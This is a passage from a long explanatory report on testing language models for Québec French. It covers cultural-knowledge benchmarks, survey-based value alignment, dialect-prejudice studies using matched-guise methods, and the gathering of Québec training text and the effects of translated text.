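*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) has the comparison set that the Wikipedia study lacks. Its 4,756 questions come from a single Basque source. Some are about the Basque Country, such as where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born, and others are about the wider world, such as who wrote the music for James Bond. Each question has three answer options, and a professional service translated all the questions into English.

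On the English version, GPT-4 Turbo answered 91.7% of the global questions and 72.2% of the Basque ones correctly. The average gap across all the models was 27 points. A developer who had tested the models only on the global questions would have thought the best ones had little left to learn. These models date from early 2024, so the scores don't show how well current models would do, but the method still works.

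Training Llama 2 70B on Basque text raised its score on questions about Basque subjects from 49.2% to 62.6% and lowered its score on global ones from 77.7% to 73.6%. These questions were in English, so the model had learned facts from Basque text that it could use in another language. The transfer was incomplete, since the retrained model did even better on the local questions when they were in Basque. Translating questions from Basque into English also helped less with local subjects than with global ones, which is a reason to doubt that the Canadian workaround would work as well for subjects that mostly Quebecers write about.

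*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises *BertaQA* because the correct answer is always among the options and the local questions tend to contain names that reveal the culture, such as "Julian Retegi" in a Basque question. Both features probably raise the scores. Because of the names, *BertaQA*, like the Québec insurance test, can't measure what a model assumes by default.

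### Knowing a custom and using it

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) checked how much the answer options affect the results. They wrote 296 questions about the customs of the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria, and asked each one both with four options and as an open question. The wrong options included Western customs and generalisations about Africa, much like the Ontario rule in the deposit question.

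On multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time in English and 46.1% of the time in Igbo. But when native speakers graded open-ended answers, most models showed little accurate cultural knowledge even in English, and their knowledge was not significantly worse in Igbo. Switching to Igbo mainly harmed the wording and social appropriateness of the answers. A 99% multiple-choice score is therefore very weak evidence of cultural knowledge, perhaps because the right option was easy to spot. Automatic judges agreed with the native speakers about the quality of the language but not about whether the content was true to Igbo culture, so a developer who tests for Québec customs will need Quebecers to check the answers.

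A model may also know a custom and still get it wrong in a story. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people from 71 regions of India to mark errors in stories that six models had set in their regions. They found problems in 88% of the 540 stories. In an earlier round, one reader objected that a story presented khakhra, a crisp packaged snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The team then turned the marked errors into direct questions. The models answered 76.9% of these correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they often had the relevant fact but failed to use it in the stories.

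The 88% includes stories whose only problem was spelling or faulty logic, and nobody marked up stories by human writers for comparison. Still, a model could state a fact correctly but fail to apply it in a story. In Québec, for example, most leases run from July 1 to June 30, and many households move on the same day. A model may explain this correctly when asked, then write a short story set in Montréal in which a couple signs a lease in October without comment. Testing for this requires asking the model to write something and having local readers mark the mistakes.

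### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Values are harder to test because there is no handbook with the right answers. Researchers usually give a model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of the people who took it. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks more than 1,000 people in each country about subjects such as religion and politics. The model states what percentage it would assign to each option, and a formula compares this with the percentages in the survey:

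alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale for the two sets to match. The model's score for a country is the average result over all questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

Here is an invented question with four options.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
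| Survey | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The distance is calculated from running totals of the percentages, added from left to right. After each of the first three options, the totals are 10, 30 and 70 for the survey and 20, 50 and 80 for the model. The differences are 10, 20 and 10 points, which add up to 40 points, or 0.4 steps. Dividing by 3 gives 0.133, so the alignment is 0.867.

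A model can score 0.867 even when half its simulated respondents agree with a statement, compared with 30% of real respondents. A uniform answer, with 25% on every option, would get the same score. GPT-5 had the best average in the study, at 0.862. Anyone who reports such a score should also give the score for a uniform answer.

Comparing scores between countries is more informative than looking at each score alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and its answers were not especially close to those of people in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that this reflects the large amount of English and Spanish text online.

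The way questions are asked can also create a misleading result. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence that models' answers to political surveys can become statistically random after researchers correct for the order of the options. Order-robust accuracy addresses the same problem in tests of Québec words. Liu and colleagues avoided making the model pick an option by asking for percentages, but ordinary users don't usually get answers in that form. Someone who asks whether to move her aging father into a care home gets advice, and a survey score doesn't show which values shaped it.

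### Telling the model which culture to adopt

An easy way to change a model's default is *cultural prompting*, or telling the model in its instructions which country's culture to reflect. Luther and Brown (2025) tried this on eight models in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, using a 24-question survey that measures six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and discomfort with uncertainty. They then added up how far each model's scores were from the published scores of six countries.

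Without any cultural prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. When prompted to reflect France, all eight were still closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. With this prompt, the models' combined distance from France grew from 1,310 to 1,489.

If a prompt that names France can't make a model answer as French people do, one that names Québec seems unlikely to work for Quebecers. But the scores are less reliable than they look. The formula for each dimension includes a constant, which Luther and Brown set so that the midpoint of the scale is 50. France has a higher published score than the United States for discomfort with uncertainty, so a larger constant for that dimension would move every model towards France even if its answers stayed the same. The models also gave nearly the same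 answers to 10 of the 24 questions whichever culture the prompt named, so a few questions account for most of the differences.

Liu and colleagues got better results with their own method. They told models to answer as a member of a country's population, asked the questions in that country's language, or did both.

| Average alignment | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
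| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Naming the country helped about as much as changing the language, and doing both helped most. The gains are small on this scale, though many are statistically significant. Since the two studies disagree about whether naming a country works, a developer should measure the effect for the community in question. In Québec, the two methods might also work against each other, because using French could shift the answers towards France while naming Québec shifted them towards Québec.

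### What a national average hides

Both studies compare models with whole countries, so the best they could show about Québec is how well a model matches Canada. Suppose a survey asks Canadians whether shops should close on Sundays. In this invented example, 22% of the country's people live in Québec, where 70% say yes, and 40% say yes elsewhere. The national figure is

0.22 × 70 + 0.78 × 40 = 46.6%

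A model that also puts support at 46.6% matches Canada as a whole, but is 6.6 percentage points off for Canada outside Québec and 23.4 points off for Québec. With only two options, its alignment score is 1.0 for Canada and 0.766 for Québec, which is lower than DeepSeek-R1's score for Egypt.

The error for a minority is the difference between the two groups multiplied by the *majority's* share of the population, here 30 × 0.78, or 23.4 points. A smaller community has less influence on the average, so the average fits it worse. A group that made up 2% of the country and differed from everyone else by the same 30 points would be 29.4 points from the national figure.

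Some researchers study groups below the national level. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), for example, trains models to predict the survey answers of groups within the United States. But none of the value studies described here has separate samples for Québec, Catalonia or the Basque Country, and published tests of models against such samples appear to be scarce.

A first test for Québec might not need a new survey. If an existing national survey recorded where people live, a developer could score models against the Québec answers alone. A survey of 1,000 Canadians would include about 220 people in Québec if it sampled the provinces in proportion. At 70% support, the margin of error for 220 people is about 6 points either way. That is too wide to rank good models, but an error of 23 points would be easy to detect.

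### Whether to aim for the average

Liu and colleagues suggest that models should ideally match the average of human opinion worldwide, since no model can match every country at once. A model matched to Québec's average instead would fit Quebecers better, but 30% of the Quebecers in the Sunday example would still disagree with it. An average can also describe almost nobody. If half a town strongly favours something and the other half strongly opposes it, the average opinion is neutral.

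The alignment formula partly avoids this by comparing the full spread of answers, but a chatbot gives each person one answer at a time. To reproduce the 70–30 split, it would have to support Sunday closing in seven conversations out of ten and oppose it in three, so two neighbours could get opposite advice for no reason. If it always took the majority's side, its answers would not match the split, and it would lecture the minority.

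Tests of culture can hide this disagreement. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed any question on which their Igbo speakers couldn't reach a consensus. That makes sense for a test with right answers, but the test then covers only the parts of the culture that those speakers agree on. They also had models answer as people from two Igbo states, in roles such as a teenage boy or a professor. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered that of several other models, so describing the user in more detail doesn't reliably capture differences within a community.

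A model has the strongest reason to match a community on its rules and shared conventions. Given that the woman lives in Montréal, it should assume that her landlord can't demand a deposit and that her lease probably ends on June 30, since neither depends on her opinions. It should also be able to report that Sunday closing is more popular in Québec than elsewhere in Canada, because that is a fact about the place and she may ask about it. But it shouldn't infer her own view from what most of her neighbours think.

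A developer can use survey data to test the first half of this, by asking the model what percentage of Quebecers support Sunday closing and comparing its answer with the surveyed 70%. To test the other half, the developer could have one user ask for help with a letter supporting Sunday closing and another with a letter opposing it, and then have Quebecers from both camps judge whether the two letters are equally good.

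## Testing whether speakers are judged or served worse

Suppose the woman in Montréal writes to a landlord in everyday Québec French, and the landlord pastes her message into a chatbot and asks whether she would make a good tenant. Even if the chatbot interprets every word correctly, it might rate her lower than if she had written the same thing in the French of France. This would be prejudice shown in a decision, which differs from openly stated prejudice, such as calling Quebecers badly educated when asked about them. She might also get worse service, such as a vaguer or more condescending answer about her rights as a tenant than someone who writes like a Parisian would get. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

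### From Montréal voices to language models

The usual method for detecting hidden prejudice comes from Montréal. In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues wanted to know what people there thought of French and English speakers without asking them directly. According to the linguist Harold Schiffman, they recorded the same short passage in both languages, spoken by bilingual people who could pass as native speakers of either. Listeners then rated each voice for traits such as intelligence and dependability. *Judging Personality from Language Usage*, a 1968 study from the Philippines, explains that experimenters hid the repetition by never playing one speaker's two recordings in a row, and that listeners believed every voice belonged to a different person.

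This is a *matched-guise test*. The speaker and the content stay the same, so a difference in ratings should come from attitudes to the language. In Lambert's study, French-speaking listeners, like English-speaking ones, rated the English voices higher on many traits. *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal* (Laur, 2016) describes a 2004 version that used a representative sample of Montrealers to find out how far a listener's own language explains the ratings.

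Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found each of a list of adjectives as the next word. The prompt never mentions race. The score for an adjective is

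association = average of log [ P(adjective after the AAE text) / P(adjective after the standard text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the AAE tweet and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair contributes log(1.5), or about 0.41. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with standard English. The average also covers several prompt wordings, because small changes can shift the probabilities unpredictably.

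Translated pairs control for content, but people who write in different varieties tend to write about different things. The team therefore ran a second version with unrelated tweets, which is closer to real life but can't separate dialect from topic. The results were similar.

### What models said and what they decided

When the prompt named African Americans, the five adjectives GPT-4 associated with it most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained only text in African American English (AAE), they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". A developer who tested only the first kind of prompt would have concluded that the model was unprejudiced, or even flattering.

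Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions about speakers. The models associated AAE with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the study's preprint, reports two imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. In the first, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In the second, where the defendant was a murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of standard English writers. Real courts don't decide cases this way, and the figures are dated because the models ranged from GPT-2 to an early GPT-4, but they show that dialect alone could change a model's choice.

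### German dialects, shown and named

Newer models show the same pattern in German. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects and related regional languages, such as Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a standard German translation that a native speaker had checked. Ten models saw a passage by "Writer A" and its counterpart by "Writer B". In one task, they assigned ten adjectives to the two writers, five that fit a stereotype of dialect speakers and five opposites. The score is

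bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that are opposites − 1

If a model assigns four of five words like "illiterate" to the dialect writer and four of five words like "scholarly" to the standard writer, the bias is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Splitting both sets of words evenly between the writers gives 0, and assigning every word according to the stereotype gives 1. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating the dialect writer with lack of education.

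In the other task, the models invented short profiles of the two writers and then made decisions about them, such as sending one to a career-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. On decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, meaning it made the stereotyped choice about 19 times out of 20. Some of the other traits in the study are less troubling. German dialects have more speakers in the countryside, so a model that recommends a house near open fields is making a crude guess about where someone lives, but the same guess would do real damage in a hiring decision.

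In 88% of the decision comparisons where the two methods differed significantly, bias was higher when the prompt only said that one writer used a German dialect than when it showed text in that dialect. This seems to contradict the results for AAE, where the open statements were the favourable ones, but Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, and have probably done much less to stop them from insulting speakers of Bavarian.

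Both German tasks show the two writers together, which may enlarge the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the AAE tweets and their translations from 1 to 5 on traits such as politeness and intelligence. The models favoured standard English when given the tweets separately, and in most cases favoured it more when given both together. The average effect grew by 52% for DeepSeek-V3, but some other Llama versions did not show a consistent increase. With the tweets side by side, naming the dialect widened the gap further for two of the models.

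The largest gaps in the separate ratings were for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated. Because the prompt asked about the tweet itself, some of the difference could reflect a judgment of informal writing, or a failure to understand it, rather than a judgment of the person. The effect of comparison still matters for the woman in Montréal, because a landlord with twelve applicants will ask the chatbot to rank them.

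### Straattaal in people and in models

A test of a model is easier to interpret if people have taken it too. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave people and models closely matched tasks in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is a Dutch urban youth variety with words from several migrant languages, such as *doekoe* for money.

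Eighty-three Dutch speakers took a test of *implicit* (automatic) attitudes, in which they sorted words and names with two keys as fast as they could. Sometimes Straattaal words shared a key with names like Mohamed and Samira, and sometimes with names like Martijn and Laura. People respond faster when things they associate share a key. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong link between Straattaal and the migrant names. The participants also reported their *explicit* attitudes by rating Straattaal and standard Dutch on 100-point sliders. They placed Straattaal 45 points closer than standard Dutch to "with migration background" and 44 points closer to "negative".

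Reaction times mean little for a model, so seven models instead picked one of two names for each word. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. On the sliders, Claude and GPT-5.1 linked Straattaal to migrants about as strongly as people did. Both placed it about 45 points closer to low social class than standard Dutch, but rated it only 6 and 10 points more negatively. Those averages include runs in which the model had to answer as a Straattaal user, which made it prefer Straattaal. Without an assigned role, the gap across all seven models was roughly 25 points, compared with 44 for people.

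So the models had learned who speaks Straattaal but were less hostile to it than the Dutch participants were. The link to migrants is partly accurate, since the variety arose among them, but using that link to decide who gets an apartment is prejudice.

The study also casts doubt on applying the word "implicit" to models. Forty more people did the models' name-picking task, and in 100 of 160 rounds they gave every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other. They had apparently noticed the two categories and deliberately sorted the words by them. GPT-5 Mini's perfect score on the German adjectives could have the same explanation. The score shows that the model has learned the stereotype, but the career-fair choices are better evidence that a stereotype affects its decisions.

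### Spelling, unfamiliar text and prestige

AAE tweets contain spellings such as *cus* and *feelin*, so a model might be reacting to what looks like careless typing. Hofmann and colleagues therefore tested eight features of the dialect one by one. All eight evoked the stereotypes, and most of these features are grammatical, such as leaving out "is". Bui and colleagues compared the dialect passages with standard German that they had damaged by randomly swapping letters or whole words, changing about half the words. Every model showed more bias against the dialect than against the damaged text, except on friendliness.

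These controls make it unlikely that errors explain the whole effect. But randomly inserted errors don't resemble the mistakes people make, and a reader might forgive a typo more easily than a grammar mistake that people are taught to avoid at school. For French, a fairer control would be standard text with common errors, such as confusing *-é* and *-er*.

Models might also penalise language they predict poorly. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on four varieties of English, using adjectives that describe tenants, neighbours and roommates. The correlation between a variety's perplexity (how poorly the models predicted its text) and its share of negative associations was 0.92. However, this correlation rests on only four points, and one of them, standard American English, is zero by definition.

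The study tested two varieties from Nigeria, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and only the standard has prestige. Negative adjectives were more probable after Pidgin than after standard American English (by 0.123 on the log scale) and less probable after Nigerian Standard English (by 0.167). Prejudice against Nigerians alone can't explain these opposite results. Formality might explain them, because a language model had produced the Nigerian sentences from tweets and the standard versions came out more formal.

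The effects were also small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect text with a trivial detail, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores moved nearly as much. For Pidgin-speaking roommates, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable, which is hard to read as a stereotype. A Québec test needs the same kind of baseline to show how far its scores move when only a trivial detail changes.

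### Poorer replies

None of this shows how a chatbot treats someone who is simply talking to it. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real letters, posts and text messages in ten varieties of English and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies. Raters found GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, such as Jamaican and Indian English, 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message than its replies to standard American and British English. They also rated the replies to the less prestigious varieties 10% more respectful, perhaps because standard English sounds polite. Replies to African American English did not seem more stereotyping than those to the standard varieties.

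The study used real messages, which partly addresses the complaint that these tests use artificial text. But it did not match the messages across varieties. Singaporeans rated replies to text messages and Kenyans rated replies to letters, so the topics, formality and raters differed as well as the language variety. The figures are therefore good evidence that speakers noticed problems, but weaker evidence that dialect caused them.

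Telling the model to imitate the user did not help. GPT-3.5's imitations were more stereotyping than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's were warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean called an exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy". GPT-4 did narrow the gap between varieties, but only because its imitations of standard English got worse too.

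### What safety training changes

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable the five strongest adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

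The model's statements about the group improved greatly, but the change in its hidden associations was too small to distinguish from chance. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that human feedback was the reason. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly by applying three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B, using data about helpfulness and harmlessness. None changed the hidden associations much, while the open associations changed more. Open prejudice still remained in every model they compared, with the traits most strongly tied to African Americans by name being unfavourable on average.

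Their results also cast doubt on the idea that all models share one hidden prejudice. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English, so averaging the favourability of those traits could make the model look fair.

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood AAE better but also showed more hidden prejudice. In the German decision task with text samples, 22 comparisons between models in the same family showed a significant difference, and the larger model was more biased in all of them.

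Training aimed at the problem has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give an AAE tweet the same ratings as its standard translation. When the tweets were rated separately, the training narrowed the average gap between the two versions on half of the traits and widened it on others, though the paper's lists of improved traits are inconsistent. The benefit was less reliable when the two versions were rated side by side. So the best-supported claim for safety training is that it reduces insults to named racial groups. None of these studies isolated its effect on the quality of replies to dialect speakers.

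### Whether a forced choice predicts a real one

One objection to testing German dialects in writing is that they are mostly spoken, and users would rarely give a chatbot a Wikipedia article in Saterfrisian. Bui and colleagues reply that dialect appears in informal writing such as chat messages. The objection is weaker for AAE, because the tweets were real, and it would have little force for Québec French, which people write every day.

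A more serious worry is that the studies forced the models to choose. A novelist asked to invent two characters from two writing samples and give them jobs might rely on stereotypes too, but would not hire that way. A deployed chatbot can answer that a message about the weather reveals nothing about its writer's honesty. It may also receive a full application in which dialect is a minor detail. None of these studies tracked a real hiring or housing system, and Kondapally and colleagues state that their scores do not translate directly into outcomes.

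A landlord who asks a model to rank applicants also forces a choice, so the concern about forced-choice tests is a reason to make them more realistic. They should include the rest of the application and allow the answer "there is no way to tell".

### A test for Québec French

No published test appears to measure whether models judge or serve people worse for writing Québec French. *QFrBLiMa* measures only whether a model can recognise the variety.

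Models have picked up social associations from wording alone in English, German and Dutch, so they probably do in French too. The differences between naming a variety and giving an example of it, and between rating people separately and together, are also worth testing in French.

The stereotypes vary with local history. The link between AAE and crime comes from American racism, and the link between Straattaal and migrants comes from Dutch history. The adjectives differed even among low-prestige varieties of English. As tenants, the AAE writer was judged above all "unstable" and the Pidgin writer "corrupt". A Québec test should therefore take its traits from studies of what French speakers think of one another's French. It should also treat educated Québec writing separately from everyday speech, since the Nigerian results suggest that a community's prestigious variety can avoid the penalty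 entirely.

A test needs four versions of the same message to separate the effect of region from the effect of formality. The scores here are invented answers to "How good a tenant would this person be, from 1 to 5?"

| | Québec wording | Wording of France |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Bonjour, votre appartement est-il encore libre? J'ai un bon emploi et je ne fume pas. Envoyez-moi un courriel. **(4.2)** | Bonjour, votre appartement est-il encore libre ? J'ai un bon emploi et je ne fume pas. Envoyez-moi un e-mail. **(4.2)** |
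| Casual | Allô, votre appart est-tu encore libre? J'ai une bonne job pis je fume pas. Envoyez-moi un courriel. **(3.1)** | Salut, votre appart est encore libre ? J'ai un bon boulot et je fume pas. Envoyez-moi un mail. **(3.7)** |

Writing casually lowers the score of the person from France by 0.5 points and the Quebecer's by 1.1. The extra 0.6 is the penalty specific to casual Québec French. A developer who compared only the careful and casual Québec messages would have mistaken the whole 1.1 for prejudice against the variety, while one who compared only the two careful messages would have seen no prejudice.

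Developers should repeat such a test after training a model on Québec text. Khan and colleagues warn that training on Québec slang can strengthen stereotypes that link it to a class or region, and their training text over-represents young, urban people who are active online.

To test service, the developer could send a chatbot the same question about tenants' rights in all four versions and have Quebecers rate the answers without seeing which version produced them. The raters would check whether each answer includes the right rule and enough detail to act on, and separately whether it is condescending. An answer in simpler French is fine if it still includes the rule that the landlord can't demand a deposit.

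## Finding text, and deciding when to use translations

If tests show that a model handles Québec French badly, the obvious remedy is to train it on more Québec French, but little text is available. Khan and colleagues gathered 86.57 million tokens. According to *QFrBLiMa*, Llama 3.1, one of the models they retrained, was originally trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 170,000 times as many.

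### What the Québec corpus contains

The corpus (collection of text) comes from nine sources.

| Source | Years | Million tokens | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature from an online library, the Bibliothèque électronique du Québec | 1800–1960 | 15.44 | Public domain |
| Wikipedia articles about Québec | 2008–2025 | 31.15 | Open licence |
| *Le Soleil*, a Québec City newspaper | 2000–2025 | 5.86 | Copyrighted, used with permission |
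| Transcribed interviews | 2012–2019 | 0.76 | Non-commercial |
| Facebook comments on *Le Soleil* posts | 2020–2023 | 2.40 | Restricted by the platform |
| Dépotoir, a general forum | 2009–2025 | 22.82 | Non-commercial |
| MontrealRacing, a forum about cars | 2003–2025 | 4.23 | Non-commercial |
| Comments on Québec YouTube channels | 2006–2025 | 2.15 | Non-commercial |
| Comments in Québec groups on Reddit | 2025 | 1.76 | Non-commercial |

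Wikipedia and Dépotoir make up 62% of the corpus. Dépotoir supplies two-thirds of the informal text, so a model trained on this corpus learns casual Québec French mostly from one website's regular users. The interviews, which are the only spontaneous speech, account for less than 1%.

The Wikipedia articles are a weaker sample of Québec French than their size suggests. The team took articles linked to Wikipedia's Québec portal and presumed that Quebecers had written most of them. But people from elsewhere can also write about Québec, and the selection leaves out what Quebecers wrote on unrelated subjects. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* found that removing these articles from the training text made no difference to one model's score on Québec idioms.

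Khan and colleagues also list the groups their corpus under-represents, including rural communities, older people, Indigenous speakers and immigrants. Training on it could help a model understand how young Montrealers write without making it more useful to a retired fisherman in Gaspésie, and a single score for "Québec French" would not show the difference.

The team compares its corpus with the amounts of text that other projects used to adapt models.

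| Language | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Québec French | 0.085 |
| Galician | 0.34 |
| Catalan | 0.445 |
| Sorbian | 1.2 |
| Basque | 4.2 |
| Kazakh | 45 |
| German | 65 |
| Hindi | 400 |

These figures can be far from the amount of text that exists, as with Sorbian, a Slavic minority language of eastern Germany. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) lists only about 15 million words of Upper Sorbian, the larger of the language's two forms, in FineWeb-2, a huge public collection of web text. Most of the 1.2 billion "Sorbian" tokens were therefore probably repeated or in other languages. The Hindi project used synthetic text as well.

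More Québec text exists than Khan and colleagues collected. To train the classifiers for *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury added debates from Québec's National Assembly, reports by its Auditor General and news from Radio-Canada. Their collection has about 469,000 Québec passages. But the additions are all institutional or journalistic, so they do little to represent the groups missing from Khan and colleagues' data.

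### How usable text gets lost

Much of the Québec French on the web never reaches a training set, or reaches it labelled only as French. A developer who wants just the Québec pages needs another program to separate them from the rest.

The classifiers in *QFrBLiMa* identified the region of new passages from familiar sources more than 95% of the time. But Québec pages are a small share of the French web, so a collection built with such a classifier can still contain many pages from elsewhere. Suppose a developer runs a classifier with 95% accuracy on a million French pages, of which 50,000 are from Québec. It finds 47,500 of the Québec pages, but it also mislabels 5% of the other 950,000, which adds another 47,500. Half of the resulting collection is from somewhere else. Choosing whole sites known to be from Québec, as Khan and colleagues did, avoids this problem but is limited to sites the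 developer already knows about.

Sorting by country can also exclude text from minority language communities. *Marco-MoE* (2026) kept regional web documents only if they scored above 7 for quality and the predicted country matched the document's main language. This makes sense for Turkish, but if the rule pairs French with France, it rejects a French page from Trois-Rivières because the predicted country is Canada.

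Quality filters remove still more text. They score web pages and discard the low scorers, which gets rid of spam and gibberish, but Oldenhof and colleagues cite earlier research showing that these filters disproportionately classify non-standard writing as low quality. The same bias affects the filtered English text behind the large translated corpus released in *MultiSynt/MT*. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) warn that it favours factual prose and formal writing over speech-like, dialectal and local text. Such a filter would probably keep the Auditor General's reports and discard "Heille, checke tes courriels".

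Khan and colleagues cleaned their text very lightly, removing web formatting and extra spaces but keeping unusual spellings. That is practical for nine hand-picked sources, but text from the whole web needs some filtering. A developer can at least run the filter on text known to be from Québec and read what it rejects.

Permissions are the remaining obstacle. Only the books and the Wikipedia articles, 54% of the corpus, are free for anyone to reuse. A company building a commercial model could try to buy a licence from *Le Soleil*, but the terms listed for the interviews, forums and comments would exclude *all* of the informal text. Khan and colleagues can't release some of their sources, and Chaoui and Khoury don't redistribute their collection either, so the next team has to ask for permission all over again. (Some communities write their own licences to control who reuses their text.)

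### What translation does to a text

Text translated from English differs from what people in the community would have written. Developers may still consider using it because so little native text is available, while English text is plentiful and machine translation is cheap.

*Translationese* means the traces that translation leaves in a text's wording, sentence structure and subject matter. The term goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of trace. Some appear whatever the original language was, because translated texts tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional. Others come from a particular original language and are called *interference*. In Gellerstam's example, "a silly thing happened" becomes *en fånig sak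 hände* in Swedish, which copies the English word for word. A Swede would more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened".

Having a person correct a machine translation reduces these traces but does not eliminate them. Correction also tends to fix the wording and leave the subject matter alone. Take this invented English request:

> My taxes are due April 15 and I have a bone to pick with my accountant. Help me write to him.

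A poor translation of "a bone to pick" might give the user *un os à choisir* (a bone to choose), which means nothing in French. An editor would replace it with *un compte à régler* (a score to settle). The sentence would then read well, but it would still give April 15, the American tax deadline, when most people in Québec have until April 30. An editor hired to check the French has no reason to change the date.

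Kunz measured both kinds of trace in English text that a model had translated from 24 languages. A hundred megabytes of native English web text contained about 836,000 different word forms, while the same amount of translated text contained between 351,000 and 611,000, depending on the original language. The translations also kept the subject matter of the originals. A sample translated from Telugu, a language of southern India, mentioned people by name nearly twice as often as a native English sample of the same size.

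### Translated web pages and small Wikipedias

A developer can end up with translated text without deciding to use it. Kunz cites 2024 research showing that a high share of web text is machine-translated, especially in smaller languages. A page translated from English into French adds to the total amount of French text and reduces Québec's share of it.

In Québec, many French pages from Canadian companies and federal bodies were translated from English. They may name the right institutions and use the right words, such as *courriel*, in sentences shaped by the English original. Simple programs can detect translated text fairly reliably, but deleting everything they flag would also remove documents that Quebecers read at work every day.

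The damage is worse in languages with few writers. Wikipedia is often one of the largest collections of text in a small language, and anyone can add to it, including people who can't read what they are adding. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Kenneth Wehr, the administrator of the Greenlandic edition, had deleted most of its articles. He had found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of them, a growing number with machine translation.

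Bad articles mislead readers and end up in training data. A translation system that learns Greenlandic from them will learn their mistakes, and volunteers who use that system will add more articles with the same mistakes. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus could feed back into future translation systems in this way, and they label it as synthetic, but machine-translated Wikipedia articles usually have no such label.

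Filling a small Wikipedia with translations makes it larger, but even accurate translations would add little local knowledge and nothing that only the community knows. For example, the Bavarian facts that Pei and colleagues asked about were missing from the introductions of the German articles, so translating those introductions could not have supplied them.

French Wikipedia has enough editors to catch most bad translations, so this is a much smaller danger for Québec than for Greenland.

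### Training on native or translated text

Several recent experiments have compared models trained on native text with models trained on translations. Kunz did this in English because native text and good tests are easy to find. One model was trained on native English and the others on English translated from another language. All were very small, with 125 million parameters each.

When each model was trained on a gigabyte of text, the native model was best at predicting English travel guides, with a perplexity of 15.6 (lower is better). The models trained on translations scored between 16.9 and 21.5. On grammar, the best of them, trained on translations from Swedish, came within two points of the native model. The better the translation system handled a language, the better the resulting model predicted native English, so better translation should narrow the gap. Kunz expects larger effects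 when translating *into* a small language, because machine translation is worse in that direction.

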